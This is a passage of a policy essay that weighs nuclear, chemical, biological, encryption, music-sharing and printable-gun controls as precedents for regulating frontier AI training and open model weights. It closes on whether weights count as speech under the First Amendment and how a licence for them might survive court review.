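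| **Detectability** | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Fair for large stocks, poor for small ones | Poor, since the work fits in an ordinary laboratory | Good for large data centres, poor for what they are computing | Very poor |
| **Actors** | A few dozen capable countries | Thousands of chemical plants | A small group of laboratories | A few companies, mainly in two countries | Anyone with suitable hardware |
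| **Commercial value** | Moderate, mostly electricity | Very high | Low at first, then high | Very high | Very high |
| **Shared fear** | Strong after Hiroshima | Strong after the First World War | Strong among biologists, then weaker | Growing but disputed | Disputed |

No single condition explains why some efforts to control technology succeeded. Countries destroyed their declared chemical weapons even though the chemical industry is large and profitable, because they could ban the weapons without giving up the industry. Biologists had no scarce material to control, but they paused some genetic experiments because they shared a fear of the risks and expected the pause to be short.

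Frontier training requires scarce resources and involves few actors, which makes it easier to regulate, but its commercial value makes a long pause costly. Many companies earn money from the same models a government might want to restrict, so it is harder to ban the dangerous product while keeping the useful one.

### Where the nuclear analogy holds

Supporters of the nuclear analogy mostly apply it to training AI models. Girish Sastry and his colleagues, who made the best-known case for regulating chips, compare chips to the materials needed for a nuclear bomb. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 paper Hatz summarises, thinks inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty about as well as they have with nuclear treaties, if they focus on chips and governments develop the methods early. Nuclear inspectors had a head start, since the IAEA had existed for 11 years when countries began signing the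 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. They argue that AI has no such input because buyers smuggle chips, China can learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. They also point out that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas an old AI model is merely less useful than a new one.

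*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that nuclear energy relies on a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Horowitz and Kahn's objection to chip controls is too strong for frontier training today. Uranium ore is not especially rare either. Many countries mine it but mainly lack the factories to enrich it, just as most countries lack the factories to make advanced chips. Smuggling has also weakened nuclear controls without making them useless. Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that export controls give a country time before its rivals catch up.

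Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem for the nuclear comparison. Physics fixes the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium, within some margin for better bomb designs. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed to train a model to a given ability fell tenfold a year. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell that fast, 25 kilograms would become 25 grams in three years, and no inspector could keep track of it. A nuclear-style regime for training would therefore have to keep changing what it counts, and it might protect against any given ability for only a few years.

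The history of genetics offers a better precedent for rules on accidents inside laboratories. The NIH's containment levels matched the precautions to the experiment, and a regulator could similarly require stronger isolation for AI agents that are practising hacking. The NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that broke its rules, but frontier AI companies rely on private money, so the government would need another way to enforce such rules. Early results also reassured biologists, while the evidence on AI has so far pointed the other way, with the break-ins of 2026 giving companies new reasons to worry.

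Hatz finds that work on domestic safety rules is fairly optimistic about adapting the regulation of nuclear power stations and aviation to AI. One proposal would require developers to show in advance that a risk is below an agreed limit, as nuclear operators must.

None of these lessons applies to model weights that are already public. Even Sastry and his colleagues concede that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Libya bought a bomb design and centrifuge parts but still had to build the factories. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the finished product and can give copies to others while keeping their own.

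## Lessons from encryption and other copyable information

Published model weights are more like software and music than uranium, because people can copy them almost for free. Some opponents of AI controls conclude from the history of the internet that governments can't control information that people can copy. The best test of that claim is the US government's attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s. Determined people got strong encryption anyway, but most ordinary software lacked it for several years.

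### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A longer key therefore gives more protection against an eavesdropper who tries every key in turn.

The US government put encryption on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Companies needed a State Department licence to export encryption, though Americans could use any kind they liked at home. From 1992, software makers could export mass-market programs under looser rules if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study for Congress, found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and said it was probably a political compromise.

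A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 an MIT student found one such key in eight days using a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time for that computer to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,800 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

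Even 56-bit encryption did not stay safe for long. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The National Research Council had recommended letting companies easily export 56-bit encryption and raising the limit from time to time, Tech Monitor reported. Cheaper computing made the permitted encryption too weak to protect its users. Compute thresholds for AI also become outdated, but with the opposite effect, because cheaper training makes the models below a threshold more dangerous.

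### PGP and the printed books

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that encrypted email with keys much longer than 40 bits. He gave it to friends, one of them put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people in many countries had been using PGP for years, and a conviction would not have taken it away from them.

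The export rules also exempted printed source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later PGP's makers exported a newer version as thousands of printed pages, which volunteers in Europe scanned and turned back into a working program.

### The Clipper chip

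In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to provide strong encryption for telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it, so that police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to a call.

Every call on a Clipper telephone carried a block of data that identified the chip and helped police recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked this block with a code only 16 bits long. A caller could try fake blocks until one passed, after about 65,536 attempts on average, and then use the chip's strong encryption without giving police a way to recover the key. Few people bought Clipper telephones anyway, since they could choose products whose keys no government held.

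The administration next used export licences to promote the same idea. From late 1996, companies could export 56-bit encryption if they agreed to develop a key-recovery system within two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The government dropped that condition in 1998. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

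The Clipper chip is a warning for on-chip verification of AI, because a flaw in the verification mechanism could help people evade it or let an attacker interfere with other people's computers.

### Bernstein's lawsuit

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code fitted on fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and he needed a licence to export the code, a paper about it or a set of instructions in English. Posting the code online could count as an export because foreigners could read it. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech under the First Amendment.

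In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the government argued that it was regulating what cryptographers' source code did, not the ideas in it. A Ninth Circuit panel rejected that argument by two votes to one. The majority compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, and said that expression doesn't lose its protection just because it also has a function.

The panel objected that officials could refuse a licence on almost any grounds or delay indefinitely, and that applicants could not appeal to a court. It did not rule out licensing altogether.

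The panel's opinion never became a lasting precedent, although people often cite this case as having settled that code is speech. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before more judges. The government then loosened its rules, so the court sent the case back in April 2000. Bernstein lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Another appeals court did hold in 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code.

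### What the controls achieved

The officials behind the export controls didn't expect them to work forever. According to the National Research Council, they wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and to learn what companies were developing, since licence applicants had to describe their products. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose the ability to read foreign messages.

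The controls had some success by that modest standard. The Council concluded that they had slowed the use of encryption around the world. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into everyday programs. A survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but a separate program is less convenient than encryption that comes with a browser. Many of the foreign products also had obvious weaknesses, such as a British program that accepted a single-character key.

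Large firms complied with the export rules even when doing so made their American customers less safe. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops but offered only a 40-bit version for download, because foreigners could download it too. Americans were free to use the strong version, but far more used the weak one because downloading was so much more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption. Customers in the United States could replace it with stronger encryption, but the Council expected many not to bother.

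The Council thought that indifference, rather than the controls, probably explained part of the delay, since few people used encryption even in the United States, where nothing prevented them. The controls did not affect major foreign powers, which designed their own encryption.

A rule against publishing AI weights would probably also work better on large companies and casual users than on capable states or determined hobbyists. But slowing the spread of encryption helped intelligence agencies automatically, because they could read messages that people had not yet learned to encrypt, while slowing the spread of AI helps defenders only if they use the extra time.

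### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

When a browser connects securely to a website, they first agree on a cipher, or method of encryption. In the 1990s programmers added weak "export-grade" ciphers so that American software could communicate with versions sold abroad. These ciphers stayed in the software after the government lifted its export limits in 2000. The blog post *Attack of the week* (2015) recalls that by 2015 people believed almost no servers still offered them.

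In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a café's Wi-Fi, could alter the browser's opening message to request an export-grade cipher. The server would reply with a weak 512-bit key. Flawed browsers accepted this key even though they had not requested one, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015). The attacker could then break the key with about $100 of rented computing and read the traffic. Many servers kept the same weak key for long periods, so breaking it once could expose many connections.

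Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that more than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable to the FREAK attack. The lecture slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* put the share at about 10% among popular sites.

Logjam, which researchers announced in May 2015, used a similar trick against a different way of agreeing on a key. Most of the work needed to break that method at export strength depended on a large prime number, and many servers used the same few primes. An attacker could do this work once, in about a week, and then break individual connections within minutes. According to the slides, 8% of popular sites were vulnerable to Logjam and 25% to DROWN, a third attack, from 2016, that exploited old export-grade ciphers.

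The government had weakened these ciphers to help it read foreign messages, and 15 years after it stopped, the ciphers exposed Americans' own bank accounts and passwords. Some restrictions on AI don't carry this risk, since a model without information about pathogens doesn't endanger its users. But a law that made developers weaken the models people use to find security flaws could leave those flaws unfixed for attackers with better tools to exploit.

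### Copied music

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster ran a central index that showed who had what. Record companies sued, a court ordered Napster to block copyrighted songs, and the service shut down in July 2001. Users moved to programs without a central index. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, the distributor of one such program, because it had encouraged people to infringe copyright. Grokster closed too, but its users could switch to file-sharing software that didn't depend on any one company.

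The record industry also sued more than 30,000 individuals over about five years. Tens of millions of people were sharing files, so each had little reason to expect a lawsuit.

Licensed services did more than lawsuits to change people's behaviour. Apple began selling individual songs online in 2003, and Spotify launched in 2008 with a free version funded by advertising. Searching a legal catalogue was easier than hunting for files that might be mislabelled or contain a virus. The lawsuits may have contributed by making the illegal services less reliable, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to streaming alone.

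A cheap, capable hosted model could draw people away from private copies of open models in the same way. But the music industry only needed to win back most listeners. Someone who wants a model with no safeguards has no reason to switch to a service that has them, however convenient it is.

### Printable guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, published files for 3D printing a plastic pistol. The State Department ordered Wilson to remove them, according to his account in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020). The department relied on the same munitions rules that had once covered PGP. Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times and put copies on file-sharing sites.

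Wilson sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated his freedom of speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let him publish. Several states then sued, and a federal judge blocked the settlement. The Commerce Department later took over most of these rules and still requires a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online.

During the legal dispute over design files, other laws applied to the guns themselves. Federal law bans guns that metal detectors cannot detect, however the owner obtained them. People with serious criminal convictions may not possess a gun, whether printed or bought, and several states require serial numbers on homemade guns. Police can enforce these laws without knowing who published the design, because a gun is a physical object that they can find and seize.

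DNA synthesis screening also relies on a physical step, but hacking doesn't require one. A model that can plan a break-in may also be able to carry it out.

### Are weights speech?

An American developer that needed a licence to publish weights could sue, as Bernstein did. A court would then have to decide whether weights are speech, which Vagle considers unclear. Courts have said little even about whether a model's output is speech. The first court to face that question said it was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and the case settled, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026). Lyons thinks the Constitution protects many chatbot outputs, but a court could agree without protecting the weights that produce them.

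Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. This is the main argument against treating weights as speech. The Bernstein opinion gives it some support, because the court stressed that source code is meant for people to read and took no position on object code, the form that a computer runs. A programmer could read Snuffle in an afternoon, but nobody could learn a method by reading Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 560 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page.

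An article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that a language model is a model of human expression and deserves the strongest protection. Scientists also publish weights so that others can check their results and study how a model works. The Ninth Circuit panel valued source code partly because it made peer review easier.

Even if weights are speech, the government can still regulate them. It would just have to justify the rule more thoroughly.

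| What a court decides | What the government usually has to show |
|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | A reasonable basis for the rule |
| Weights are speech, but the rule targets what they can do | An important goal, and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary |
| Weights are speech, and the rule targets what they express | A compelling goal, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

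Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that limits on sharing dangerous weights target what the weights do, and that courts have upheld such limits even on source code. In 2001, for example, an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it.

This distinction favours a ban based on safety tests, such as MacCarthy's, over a ban on Chinese models in general, because a test measures what a model can do. A ban based on country of origin would also have to overcome a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda sent to them from abroad.

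### A licence that could survive review

Licensing also poses a legal problem because it stops publication in advance instead of punishing harm afterwards. American courts call this a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional when it applies to speech. Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are ruled to be speech. A government that followed this advice would not have to rebuild the system if it lost in court.

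The Bernstein opinion is a useful guide to what those protections might be, because it lists what was wrong with the encryption rules. The last column of the table gives one possible design for AI.

| What the court looked for | What the encryption rules provided | What a licence for weights could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on officials' discretion | Refusal if an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests | Refusal only if the model exceeds a published score on a test for a named danger |
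| A short, fixed deadline | 90 days, but no limit once a case reached the President | A decision within 30 days, after which the developer may publish |
| Prompt review by a judge | None | A court ruling within a few weeks |

Courts have sometimes also required the government itself to go to court to block publication and prove its case. The Bernstein panel didn't decide whether this requirement applied to encryption.

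Under these protections, if an understaffed agency missed its deadline, a developer could publish a dangerous model that nobody could recall. A safer version would let a judge briefly extend the deadline when early test results were alarming. Clear published criteria would also help developers train a model to score just below the limit, so the agency would need to keep some of its test questions secret and show them only to the court.

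The government could instead argue that national security justifies the restraint. The Ninth Circuit cites a standard under which publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Publishing weights is irreversible, but the damage depends on what strangers later do with them, so the government would struggle to prove that the damage was direct and immediate. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government abandoned the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. If people can already download an equally capable Chinese model, the government will have trouble showing that an American one would add much harm.

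Rules on secure testing and on protecting weights from theft would face much less First Amendment difficulty, because they don't stop anyone from publishing. The First Amendment also limits only American governments, so the EU and China can restrict weights without satisfying it, though they have their own laws and interests to consider.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Encryption software and model weights spread easily across borders once published. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that American agencies had imposed few for that reason.

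Encryption software and model weights differ most in what it takes to create them. Phil Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP alone, using mathematics that others had already published. If the government had stopped him, somebody else could have written a similar program fairly soon. Only a few companies can build a frontier model from scratch, so preventing one of them from publishing could keep a new ability from the public for months. The history of encryption is therefore strong evidence against trying to recall published weights, but much weaker evidence against rules that apply before publication. The difference in how hard they are to create will shrink as training gets cheaper and distillation improves.

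Running the software was also easier. PGP worked on an ordinary home computer, whereas the largest open models need expensive servers.

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and by 2000 online shops and banks depended on it. The export controls made the public less secure and cost American companies sales, which gave both businesses and civil-liberties groups a reason to oppose them. Frontier models can help attackers as well as defenders, so the case for restricting the most dangerous ones is stronger than it was for encryption. But businesses are coming to depend on AI too, and broad controls would meet similar opposition. A licensing system would be easier to sustain, both politically and in court, if it blocked only the few models that failed a test for a severe danger.
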